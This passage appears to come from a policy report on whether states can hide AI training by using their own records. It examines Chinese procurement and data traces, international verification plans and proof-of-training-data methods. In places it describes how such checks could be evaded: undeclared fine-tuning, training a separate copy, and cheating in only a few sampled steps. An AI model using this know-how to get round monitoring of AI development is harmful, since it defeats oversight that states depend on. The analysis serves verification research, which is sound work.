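Training environments also reduce the need for collected text, because the model generates the text it learns from. An environment is a simulated setting, such as a computer with a faulty program on it, where a model attempts a task and software checks the result. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to make successful attempts more likely. Somebody still has to write the tasks and the checks. Reflection ran more than 100 million attempts in four weeks on about 10,500 chips, and Beam's scores were still rising with more computation.

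A state archive could supply some of these tasks, such as old intelligence questions whose answers are now known. But any developer with enough chips can build environments for general skills such as programming. Both methods therefore make a state's files less important to a general-purpose project and chips more important.

### A public base with state data on top

The most practical plan for a secret project would combine public and state data. The project could download a public web collection and pretrain its own model, which would need many chips. It could more cheaply download an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose developer has already paid to train it on 33 trillion tokens. It would then fine-tune either model on state data inside a closed network. The Pentagon's plan for classified training has the same structure but starts from a commercial model.

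State data are easily large enough for the second step. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) compares the data used at each stage for two open models. Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, and everything after the main training stages, including fine-tuning, used 45 billion. For SmolLM3 the figures were 8 trillion and 37.5 billion. In both cases the later data came to less than 1% of the pretraining data. Unit 8200's 130 to 200 billion tokens are about 1% of what Llama 3 needed for pretraining, but three to four times what Olmo 3 used after its main training stages.

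An open-weight base starts behind the best closed models. DeepSeek estimated that its own model trailed them by about three to six months. A state could accept that gap if it wanted only a capable assistant for its analysts. To overtake the leading companies, it would need better algorithms and much more reinforcement learning, and a bigger archive of government records would do little to help.

In this combination, the project never needed to crawl, so state data remove only the trace of acquiring specialised material, such as a licence for medical records, a purchase of aerial photographs, or a contractor's sudden search for speakers of one dialect. For a narrow military or intelligence project, that was the most useful data trace, since it could have revealed the project's purpose as well as its existence.

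The loss matters less for a secret general-purpose project. Its most revealing data trace would probably be the logs left by distilling a leading closed model, and no government archive contains that model's answers. To get them, the project would still have to query the model or buy transcripts from someone who had. It could avoid the logs by doing without the answers, but it wouldn't need state data to do that.

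## What traces remain when the data come from the state?

In 2023 the Shanghai Procuratorate, the city's public prosecutors, began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents to help its staff handle criminal cases. Prosecutors and courts produce such documents every day, so the office probably had no need to crawl websites or buy a licence. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, still describes the project publicly, drawing on procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements.

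Offices that join, clean and label files like these keep records of the work because they have to account for their spending and get permission from one another. Some of those records are public.

### Preparing data the state already has

Combining records is hard even for a powerful police force. The security researcher netaskari writes in *Smart policing with Chinese characters* that Chinese police long collected far more data than they could process, and that a major effort to give them analysis tools began in 2017. The police, courts, tax offices and market regulators each hold part of the country's social credit records, and Hoffman calls progress in combining them uneven.

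An observer who learned that a department was combining its files couldn't conclude that it was training a model, because the department would do much the same work to let a model look up records. Official guidelines for language models in government, translated by CSET, call for departments to combine their records and knowledge bases. One method they recommend is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds records relevant to a user's question and passes them to the model without training it on them.

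Cleaning also produces records. A Chinese national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, requires providers to check by hand at least 4,000 items from each body of training data and to find at least 96% of them acceptable. For automated checks, the threshold is 98%. Providers must also drop any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal or undesirable", a category that includes political material. Hoffman notes that the June 2026 plan for industry datasets adds official oversight of every step from collection to audit. Developers and officials keep the results of these checks, so a foreign analyst can learn from the published rules which records should exist but can't read the records themselves. A classified project that offered no public service would presumably not have to follow the standard.

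Labelling politically sensitive Chinese text is difficult to outsource abroad because foreign workers often don't understand the slang and coded language of Chinese internet users, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out. Companies therefore hire at home. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 Chinese job advertisements for online censors and found that companies still need people to interpret satire and coded speech, and to review posts in languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. A censor who marks a post as forbidden also produces a labelled example, so a state could train a model on years of such decisions without hiring any labellers, and the job advertisements would not show whether it had.

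### Military purchasing

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publishes notices of many of its purchases. For the CSET study *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find these among a much larger number of military notices, and checked part of the model's work by hand.

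The study found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract, and looked more closely at the 338 that had won two or more. Close to three-quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, most of them founded after 2010. Older suppliers still dominated the top 15 by number of contracts, 11 of which were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties.

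The 2,090 notices that gave a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. That could pay for labelling a set of sonar recordings or adapting an existing model, but not for pretraining a large one. The list of suppliers is probably more useful than the list of purchases to someone looking for a hidden project, because 25 organisations won 23% of the contracts. But a firm that does well on a public contract can later receive others by invitation, without public notice, so an outsider may be able to identify the supplier but not those contracts.

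A second CSET study looked at what the PLA asked for. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years and read a large subset by hand, concentrating on command, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting. They counted a request as AI-related if it might involve collecting, processing or labelling data, even if it did not mention a model. Several requests concerned data that the armed forces held or planned to gather:

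- storage for at least five million faces and five million vehicles
- a searchable library of video, audio, images and text, in at least ten languages, for making deepfakes
- three test datasets for software that detects deepfakes
- measurements of ocean noise, salinity and temperature, with storage and computing power to process them
- observations of objects in space that could later support AI training

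A navy can record ocean noise without buying data, but these PLA units still had to ask outside firms for somewhere to store and process the recordings. Probasco and colleagues were surprised by how specific the PLA was about sensitive subjects. They think it published these details to attract commercial firms that had never worked for the military. A unit with enough skilled staff and equipment of its own would have less reason to advertise its needs.

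Neither study includes classified documents, and a request does not mean that anyone delivered a working system. Outsiders also cannot match most requests to a supplier, because there were more than three requests for every award notice. That ratio overstates the share of purchases without an award notice, since one purchase can produce several documents, such as a statement of intent followed by a tender. The second study appeared in February 2026, 14 to 37 months after the PLA published the requests.

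A government could follow the notices as they appear, but the PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 a day, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (October 2025). At that rate, six months would bring about 4.5 million. The foundation found dozens from the previous six months that asked for tools built on DeepSeek's models. A Reuters investigation carried by BusinessWorld found a dozen such tenders from 2025, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Each investigation evidently saw only part of the PLA's purchasing.

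Most of these notices concern using a model, not training one. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system to translate, extract key information, analyse flight paths and compare images. A May 2025 request comes closer to training. In it, a PLA laboratory sought 16 Nvidia H100 chips for research that would use DeepSeek and Qwen models to study electromagnetic and infrared signatures. Sixteen chips are enough to fine-tune an existing model on the laboratory's own measurements, but the request does not show whether the laboratory planned to do that.

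McFaul and Bresnick say that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories rather than the Chinese government are developing the country's most capable models. Their documents fit that view, since the PLA would have little need to request DeepSeek's models if every unit had access to better ones. But the documents would also be consistent with a small classified programme that shared nothing with ordinary units.

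### Courts, police and prisons

Ryan and colleagues found several civilian systems built from one state body's records for use by another. The best documented is Shanghai's 206 System, which combines data from the police, prosecutors and courts. A central Communist Party commission assigned the project to the city in 2017, the AI company iFlytek built the system, and it began operating in 2019. Ryan and colleagues say it was trained on historical case data. Two academics with inside access, using data from 2018 to 2021, found that it weighed more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history, in decisions such as whether to detain them.

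Defendants, whose liberty depended on the system, received only its final recommendation. Prosecutors did not fully disclose the datasets or algorithms behind it, so two researchers learned more about the data than the defendants did.

Some traces were accidental. A March 2025 government report on the police in Bengbu, a city in Anhui province, briefly mentioned a "206 System", and Ryan and colleagues inferred from this that Bengbu had been using one too. Other traces were deliberate publicity. The same month, Fujian's prison administration announced that it was using DeepSeek to build a "knowledge graph", a map of connected facts, from prisoners' communication records, family backgrounds and risk assessments. Officials have a reason to advertise such work because the central government has told them to adopt AI. They would presumably lose that reason if it told them to keep a project quiet.

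State involvement could be easier to trace in minority-language models. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and most other commercial models are not good enough at languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan for the monitoring that the government wants. Companies have little reason to invest in such small markets, so the state provides the money and support. A grant for a Uyghur speech model is therefore stronger evidence of a state purpose than a grant for a Mandarin one, since almost any technology firm might want a Mandarin model.

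The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, funded the study, which reaches severe conclusions about the Chinese state. But the evidence for training on state records comes largely from Chinese institutions and companies, which makes it harder to dismiss. That evidence is stronger on whether a system exists than on what happened to the data. iFlytek also has its own language model, Spark, which 89 judicial bodies were using by October 2024, but the study does not establish whether Spark was trained on the case files in the 206 System.

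### Registers, papers and patents

Chinese software companies register their products with the government, and the facial-recognition study used these registrations to count firms' output. Developers must also register their algorithms and pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. Both registers name the developer, but neither would include a model that stays inside a ministry. A product may also be registered long after its maker prepared the training data.

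Researchers who want recognition have to explain what they did, including where their training data came from. In July 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The Reuters story, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026; also published by MyJoyOnline), says the practice was widespread among the documents and gave military and security-linked institutions a shortcut to specialised systems.

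These institutions could draw on state archives but still used answers from foreign models, perhaps because the answers were easier to get than files from another unit or better suited to the task. The researchers left traces of this use in the model owners' logs and in their own publications.

Papers and patents show intentions more reliably than results. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, studied the PLA's interest in using generative AI for intelligence work. It drew on military media, research papers, patent applications, procurement records and contractors' websites, and warned that these sources do not necessarily represent official policy. The Jamestown Foundation found articles in Chinese police journals on using DeepSeek to integrate case data and spot trouble before it happens. It also found that most applications were still pilots and that police mainly used the model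 to draft documents, so someone who read only the journals would overestimate what the police can do.

Patents and papers also appear late. A Chinese patent application normally becomes public about 18 months after filing, and a paper usually describes finished work. The authorities can keep the most sensitive research out of both.

### Data in company accounts

Chinese accounting rules that took effect in January 2024 created a trace that most countries lack. By December 2025, 136 companies listed on mainland Chinese stock exchanges had recorded data assets worth 3.8 billion yuan, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. That is about $560 million, or an average of $4 million per company. Some of the largest entries belong to the big state telephone operators and to iFlytek.

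Under the rules, companies value data at what they cost to produce, so an entry gives a rough idea of how much a company spent on collecting and preparing them. The entry's category also indicates what the company plans to do with the data, since data it plans to use or license are listed as intangible assets and data it plans to sell are listed as inventory. Most of the 136 companies' data were listed as intangible assets.

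An entry for data in a company's accounts is good evidence that the company controls some data and considers them valuable, but it doesn't show whether the data were used for training. The entry would look the same if a telephone operator used its records only to plan new masts, price contracts or detect fraud. The figure also wouldn't change if a state laboratory copied the data. A sale would bring in revenue, but an order to hand over the files for free might not appear in the accounts.

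The commission speculates that iFlytek's figure may include surveillance data from its work in Xinjiang, where the United States alleges that the company's technology has enabled human rights abuses. The published total doesn't show whether it does. Ministries, police forces and the army are not listed companies and publish no such accounts, so most of the data that would interest an investigator leaves no trace of this kind.

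Data registration may leave a more informative record. In July 2026 the National Data Administration published trial rules for registering rights to hold, use and manage data. Before confirming a right, a reviewer examines how the applicant collected or processed the data. If many organisations register, the process will produce files describing where their datasets came from, but Chinese reviewers will hold them.

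### Access is shrinking

Foreign researchers are finding some Chinese sources harder to reach. A researcher writing for the commission tried the likely web addresses of many data exchanges, could not open them, and suspects that China is blocking visitors from abroad. A wrong address or a broken site would produce the same failure, so the suspicion needs testing, for example by trying each address from a computer inside China. Some government platforms for public data require a China-based account and personal details to download files. Few foreigners have such an account, and using one shows the Chinese authorities which data interest the user.

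China had already limited foreigners' access to Chinese data, and to the firms that compile them, during its crackdown on technology companies after 2020. In the same years it cancelled some official economic statistics and banned private estimates that made the economy look bad. Chinese users could still get the information withheld from foreigners, but the cancelled statistics disappeared for everyone.

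Ordinary secrecy also applies to Chinese citizens, and it would exist even if no foreigner were looking. It covers classified military contracts and the data behind the 206 System, which defence lawyers could not see. An account requirement differs because it can let a Chinese student read documents that are closed to a foreign professor. A foreign government can often get round it by using a computer or a person inside China, but universities and journalists have fewer ways to do this. Losing the work of universities and journalists also hurts governments, because a state that accuses another of cheating needs evidence it can show without exposing its spies.

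The missing PLA requests are harder to classify. Probasco and colleagues say they cite none of the documents individually because they are sensitive and no longer online. The portal may simply remove old tenders, or officials may have taken these requests down after foreigners began reading them. Either way, other researchers can no longer check the originals. Saving copies early helps. Hoffman's notes, for example, link to archived versions of the Chinese dataset standards.

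A broad withdrawal of public data is poor evidence of a hidden project, because it removes traffic data and weather records too. A narrow gap can be more revealing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb. If a group of language-model researchers stopped publishing, or a single medical dataset disappeared from a catalogue while similar ones stayed, an analyst would have the same kind of reason to look closer. Analysts can notice such a gap only if they know what was available before.

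### Leaks and exposed databases

Leaks can reveal material that no official would publish. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a leaked 300-gigabyte Chinese dataset that contained 133,000 pieces of content, along with prompts for classifying and ranking sensitive material with language models. It seems to have been meant mainly for sorting posts about public opinion. The files average more than two megabytes per item, far more than a social-media post needs, so they presumably held much besides short texts.

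The prompts suggest that somebody was using a model to sort the content rather than training one. But the model's labels for 133,000 items, if human censors corrected them, would make a good fine-tuning set for a smaller model. The content alone doesn't show who prepared it, because Chinese law requires private platforms to censor their users and the state also monitors public opinion.

InterSecLab, a research group, analysed other leaked material on how China exports its censorship and surveillance technology. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the group found AI at several layers of the system. Such files can show how the parts of a system fit together, which procurement notices seldom do.

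Outsiders cannot count on a leak, which may come in the first month of a project or never, and whoever finds one has to establish that it is genuine. A classified network with no internet connection is less likely to expose a database by mistake than a contractor's rented server. People can reveal a project in either setting, as the Unit 8200 project lead did by describing the model at a public conference.

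### The remaining traces compared

The delays in this table run from when a project prepares its data. The last column assumes that the project's managers follow their own secrecy rules.

| Trace | Who can see it | How late it appears | Would a classified project leave it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement notices | Anyone who reads them before they disappear | Often before the work starts, but public studies came one to three years later | Not under its own name, though it might buy storage, chips or labelling through ordinary notices |
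| Software and algorithm registers | Anyone, for the published entries | Around the release of a product | No |
| Dataset catalogues | Registered users and Chinese officials | Whenever the holder lists the dataset | No, though a civilian dataset it copied might have an entry |
| Exchange transaction logs | The exchange and Chinese authorities | At the time of purchase | Only if it bought data, perhaps through another company |
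| Quality checks and registration files | The developer and Chinese officials | During or soon after preparation | Perhaps internally, out of foreigners' sight |
| Job advertisements | Anyone | Usually before the work starts | Possibly, in vague terms or through a contractor |
| Papers and patents | Anyone with access to the journals and patent databases | Months or years | Not normally, though its staff might publish related work |
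| Company accounts | Anyone, for listed companies | Up to four months after the financial year ends | No, though a supplier's data might appear |
| Official publicity and talks | Anyone who notices | Usually after work has begun | Only by mistake |
| Leaks and exposed databases | Whoever finds them, and later perhaps the public | Unpredictable | Possibly, most likely through a contractor or a member of staff |

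## How much harder does state data make detection?

Researchers have published several plans for catching a state that breaks an agreement on AI. None of the plans described here depends on seeing a developer acquire training data, so a state's use of its own files does not make them less effective as written. Analysts who weigh every available clue do lose one, and how much that matters depends on how good their other clues are.

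### What the published plans rely on

Wasil and colleagues list ten verification methods. Governments could use five without the suspected state's permission: satellite and other remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Three more require the state to admit inspectors to its data centres, chip factories or AI developers, and the last two would build location tracking or automatic reporting into the chips. Monitoring data acquisition isn't on the list, although they expect that an agreement might dictate what types of data a training run can use. Financial intelligence could in principle catch a large data purchase, but the purchases they discuss are mainly of chips and other hardware.

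*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers, each meant to be able to verify compliance by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. Three concern hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. An intelligence agency could look for data licences or labelling contracts, but most such traces would turn up in open-source information, which the plan treats as a supplement less robust than the six layers.

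The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed an agreement that controls chips and restricts research. Its researchers mostly treat data as part of research, because finding better ways to select or generate training data is a kind of algorithmic innovation. Scher, who works at MIRI, catalogued 28 ways to verify restrictions on research. Eight target covert projects through informants, intelligence work, interviews, searches and stings, and their descriptions do not mention acquiring data.

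Scher's catalogue includes other measures that involve data. Inspectors might review the training data used on declared chips, which requires the state's consent. Governments and companies might also stop valuable data from spreading, for instance by guarding the tasks they use for reinforcement learning. That could slow down a hidden project that needs such tasks, but outsiders can't stop a state from using its own archive.

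The plans focus on chips for reasons that have little to do with state data. Scientific advisers to the United Nations (2025) called computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because AI developers can't do without it. Scher thinks data centres and chips are the only input that leaves a notable physical footprint, though it can be tiny when a project is only doing research. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

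An agreement would also make some clues more suspicious. If states had to declare their large data centres, an undeclared one would have few innocent explanations. Buying data would still look ordinary unless the agreement covered that too.

### How many chips could a state hide?

The best-known recent attempt to estimate this comes from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. In July 2026 it proposed slowing AI development so that superintelligence would not arrive until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Under this proposal, Plan A, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that most chips are in enormous sites that are hard to conceal, and that inspectors would find the others through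 the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

In its supplement on covert projects, the group estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant computing power (an 80% interval) by the time the deal began. The estimate counts only what China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it competently, and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. A longer head start or careless American enforcement would raise the figure.

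Even 0.1% could be a lot of computing power. In the group's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. If the deal began with that stock, the interval would run from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The group's median is about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that somebody detects the project. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million now. Even the bottom of the interval is about 19 times the number of chips that Reflection used for Beam's reinforcement learning, so it would allow serious work.

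Other estimates are similar but not identical. Astral Codex Ten writes that the group expects to locate 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave slightly more hidden than the top of the published interval. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Plan A's lead author, say about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that states could declare. A MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under MIRI's proposal. The AI Futures Project acknowledges substantial uncertainty, and its staff had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the plan.

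Smuggling is the most obvious threat to the estimate, because the customer records may end with an intermediary that resold the chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total, or closer to a quarter by ChinaTalk's higher total. Ordinary companies probably use many of these chips in ordinary data centres, where inspectors could still find them. The chips would also become a smaller share of the world's stock as it grows. In the 2029 scenario, 660,000 would be about 0.3% of the 200 million total, well inside the group's interval. Smuggling would be a greater threat to the estimate if it grew as fast as the stock.

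Plan A doesn't depend on finding every chip. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's calculation that a project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and so gain a decisive advantage. The plan is meant to be complete before then. The calculation depends on how much the hidden project learns from everyone else, since algorithms spread much more easily than chips. This is partly why Plan A includes limits on algorithmic progress.

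An analyst who took the estimate seriously would expect a competent project to leave only ambiguous evidence. Several ambiguous clues, possibly including a data trace, can still add up to a strong suspicion.

### Adding up the clues

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a country has a hidden AI project. The analyst then sees three things. Unexplained construction and power use are 10 times more likely if the project exists, unusual hiring of AI specialists is 3 times more likely, and unusual data buying is 2 times more likely. These numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

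A 5% probability means odds of 1 to 19. If the clues are independent, the analyst multiplies their likelihood ratios, and 10 × 3 × 2 gives 60. The odds become 60 to 19, a probability of 60/79, or about 76%. If the state supplies the data itself and the data clue disappears, the combined ratio falls to 30 and the probability to about 61%.

| Clues the analyst can use | Combined ratio | Probability of a hidden project |
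|---|---|---|
| Construction, hiring and data | 60 | about 76% |
| Construction and hiring | 30 | about 61% |
| Hiring and data | 6 | about 24% |
| Hiring only | 3 | about 14% |

The data clue doubles the odds whatever else the analyst knows, but losing it can matter more when the stronger clues are already gone. A government would probably want an explanation from the other country at 61% without the clue or at 76% with it. If the state also hides construction, the clue raises the probability from 14% to 24%, so a government that starts investigating at 20% would act only if it had the clue.

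In the bottom two rows, a failed search for construction leaves the odds of a project unchanged. That is reasonable if the state could hide any site completely. Otherwise, the failed search is evidence against a project. If 60% of hidden projects and 6% of innocent countries would show suspicious construction, the ratio would still be 10, but finding none would multiply the odds by 0.4/0.94, or about 0.43. The probability of a project would fall to about 12% with the data clue and 6% without it.

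The clues may also share a cause. A commercial AI boom would lead a country to build data centres, hire specialists and buy data all at once, even without a secret project. In the extreme case, where the other two clues always accompanied suspicious construction, an analyst who saw all three would learn no more than one who saw only the construction. The probability would then be about 34% instead of 76%, and losing the data clue would not change it.

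A ratio of 2 for data is probably too high for web crawling, but it may be too low for a purchase of something unusual, such as sonar recordings or speech in a rare dialect. The ratio of 10 for construction is probably too high in a country where technology companies are building many data centres, but it could be far too low under an agreement that required states to declare them.

### What the analyst learns from silence

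The same method works when an analyst looks for data buying and finds none. Suppose a search would find a data trace half the time if a country had a hidden project and one time in ten if it didn't. Finding a trace would then multiply the odds by 5, which makes it stronger evidence than in the table. The search would find nothing with probability 0.5 if the project exists and 0.9 if it doesn't, so finding nothing multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The estimated probability of a hidden project drops from 5% to about 3%.

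If the state supplies the data, and a hidden project therefore shows the trace only as often as an innocent country does, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the analyst's estimate stays at 5%. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented.

The analyst wouldn't know whether a hidden project used state data. If half of such projects used it and half bought data openly, the trace would appear in 30% of them. Finding no trace would then lower the suspicion from 5% to about 4%. A mistake about the project's data source therefore has a modest effect on the estimate when the starting suspicion is low.

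The error would be larger for an analyst who treated each failed search as separate reassurance. An analyst who found no sign of construction, hiring or data buying might multiply three reductions together. But a government that can hide a data centre can probably also control who hears about the jobs and order its agencies to hand over files. Because success at one kind of concealment makes success at the others more likely, three failed searches may be worth little more than one, and multiplying the reductions would make the analyst far too confident that the country had no project.

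An analyst who knows that a state could train on its own files should spend less time looking for data purchases and more time looking for signs that those files are being prepared, such as procurement notices.

### When data signals matter more

Data signals matter more when the clues from chips are weak, as they are for small, specialised models. The six-layer plan covers uses of thousands of chips for several months, and Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse measurements of energy use may catch only large violations. The Chinese military laboratory that asked for 16 H100 chips in 2025 would have needed about 20 kilowatts to run them, roughly as much as ten electric kettles, which is too little for anyone to find the project from its electricity use.

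If, for a project like that, buying a rare kind of data had a likelihood ratio of 5 and hiring a ratio of 3, an analyst who saw both would go from 5% to about 44%, while one who saw only the hiring would go to 14%. State archives would therefore tend to remove the data clue when the analyst has few others. Missing such a project would matter less for the agreements that Scher and the AI Futures Project have in mind, because those are meant to stop superintelligence and a model that classifies sonar recordings is nowhere near that, though a rival navy might care about it a great deal.

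Data could also matter more if a project spread its training across many sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argues that nobody can hide a frontier-scale data centre, but that training spread over many small sites would weaken the signals available from satellites and power records. This is one reason why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends concentrating on tracking chips, which a project must obtain wherever it puts them, instead of relying on detecting secret data centres.

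A project needs much the same data whether it trains in one building or a hundred. If dispersal reduced the construction ratio in the table from 10 to 2, the analyst's estimate would be about 39% with the data clue and 24% without it. But a project that needs so many chips is probably building a general-purpose model, which would train mainly on public text and code, so state data would do less to hide it than to hide a small specialised model.

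In the third case, most chips are already untracked, either because smuggling has grown or because no agreement ever required anyone to count them. A state could then start a project on chips it had owned for years, with no new purchases or construction for an observer to notice. Better technology could have a similar effect even if nobody hid any more chips. Astral Codex Ten warns that AI systems which now need city-sized data centres may one day need only the sort of hardware a university owns, which would make agreements between states that don't trust each other impossible.

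Data would be one of the few inputs left to watch in such a world, but the passage of time would help whoever is hiding it. MIRI's researchers expect the number of unmonitored chips to fall over the years as chips burn out, provided that inspectors control the new ones. Copied files don't wear out in the same way, and a project that collected its data before monitoring began would need more only for recent events or new abilities.

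Hiring may become a weaker clue as well. Scher expects AI systems to do a much larger share of AI research within the next several years. Once they can do it without experts, a secret project would need chips but hardly any specialists, so there would be little hiring to notice. In the table, without the hiring clue, an analyst who sees construction and data buying is at about 51%, and one who sees only construction is at about 34%. The same AI systems could also write much of a project's training data, which would weaken the data signal even if the state had no archive to offer. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence work would probably be the most effective ways to find covert projects. Neither depends on where the data came from, since a clerk who copies ten years of police files for an unexplained project knows about it even if no outside company does.

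## Could inspectors check which data a state used?

A state that signed an agreement on AI might let inspectors into its data centres, where they could ask for the training data directly instead of looking for crawlers or contractors. It would be hard for them to confirm that the state had shown them the data it used. A state that trained a model on intercepted messages could hand over a copy of the public web and say it had trained the model on that. A published summary like the one EU law requires would not confirm the state's claim, because the developer writes it.

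### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the term "proof of training data" for a procedure that checks a developer's claim about which data it used to train a model. In the paper's version, the developer hands over the dataset, the training code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved at intervals during training. Developers of large models routinely save checkpoints anyway.

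Inspectors could check which data a state used by repeating the whole training run, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Choi and colleagues propose tests that need less computing power.

Before training, the developer puts every item of data through a hash function, which turns a file into a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Together, the strings produce a random seed that fixes the model's starting parameters and the order of the training data. Any change to the declared dataset therefore changes the whole course of training. This stops a developer from working backwards from a finished model, either by starting from parameters close to the finished ones or by inventing examples that push the model towards them.

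The inspectors then look for signs that the model learned from the declared data. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has not seen, and the effect fades as training continues. Inspectors sample items the developer claims to have used between two checkpoints and measure how much better the later checkpoint predicts them than the earlier one. Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

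Inspectors measure how far the parameters moved between checkpoints and rerun the training for any interval that looks odd. The new parameters never match the originals exactly, because chips introduce small random differences, so inspectors accept a mismatch up to a set limit.

Choi and colleagues tried to cheat their own tests, mostly using a 124-million-parameter model they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text in 18 intervals.

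| Form of cheating | What the developer does | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins checkpoints from two training runs to hide the early data of the second | A sudden jump in the parameters, and no memory of data from before the join |
| Interpolation | Invents checkpoints to smooth over that jump | The invented checkpoints show no fresh memory of the declared data |
| Subtraction | Claims data that it did not use | Too many of the claimed items leave no sign of learning |
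| Addition | Trains on undeclared data as well | The parameters move unusually far, and retraining gives a different result |

A state that secretly trained on its own files would be adding data to the set it declared. The memory test cannot catch this, because inspectors cannot test for text they don't know about. Retraining did catch it when the researchers added computer code equal to 5% of one interval's data, or roughly 24 million tokens. But they warn that modest additions in a few intervals would go undetected. A state might also disguise an addition by leaving out some of the declared data, or by secretly making each training step smaller. The method does not cover reinforcement learning, because the data do not exist until the model produces them.

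These gaps matter a great deal for state-held data because a government would most likely use it for fine-tuning, and a fine-tuning set can be far smaller than the addition detected in the experiment. A state could also train its declared model honestly, pass every test, and then fine-tune a copy on secret files in another building. The proof would still be correct, but it would not cover the copy.

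### What later work has added

Several later methods check individual training steps. In *PoTS* (2025), an auditor repeats each step soon after the developer takes it and raises an alarm if the two resulting models differ too much, so the auditor can detect tampering during training. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, the adjustments that the training algorithm calculates at each step, and saves work by auditing only part of the run.

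In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) made the biggest advance on detecting undeclared data. Their software records a compact fingerprint of the model and a hash of the data at every step, links the records so that nobody can alter one unnoticed, and replays about 1% of the steps, chosen at random. It caught added data that the memory tests miss. With the software running, training took at most 1.19 times as long on the largest model they tried, which had two billion parameters.

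Replaying random training steps is still less likely to catch a developer who needs to cheat in only a few steps. If a replay always exposes a bad step and inspectors replay 1% of all steps, a developer who cheats in 300 steps has about a 5% chance of escaping detection, while one who cheats in ten has about a 90% chance. Inspectors could reduce this risk by always replaying the last part of training, where a small addition of data would probably have the most lasting effect.

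Liu and Sharma's practical version also assumes that the developer cannot forge or alter a small sealed program running on its own machines. That is reasonable for their purpose of letting researchers trust one another's published results, but an intelligence service with physical control of the hardware would be a much stronger opponent. A two-billion-parameter model is also less than a hundredth the size of the largest open-weight models.

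Scher cites Choi and colleagues' method as a way to check restrictions on training data, but says it needs more research before inspectors could use it. Although Scher does not list what is missing, the gaps that Choi and colleagues report in their own method are enough to justify that view. The later methods have closed only some of them.

Even a perfect proof would show only which data the developer used, so an agreement would still need a rule about which data to allow. Scher's example is limiting computer code to 5% of training data, to stop models from becoming good at AI research. Reflection's Beam, trained on about 35% code, would exceed that limit. Such a rule would restrict a general-purpose model far more than a ban on using police files would, and inspectors could enforce it without reading anyone's personal records.

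### Tests on a finished model

Inspectors who have the model but no trustworthy account of its training could use membership inference, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Most methods rely on the model predicting text unusually well if it was trained on that text.

Methods for detecting whether a text was in a large model's training data perform poorly. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of them on models whose full training data are public, so they could check the answers. They matched the texts inside and outside the training data for features such as vocabulary and, where possible, date. The best methods reached an AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. One of the joint best was also among the simplest. It compares how well the model predicts a text with how far ordinary file compression shrinks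 it.

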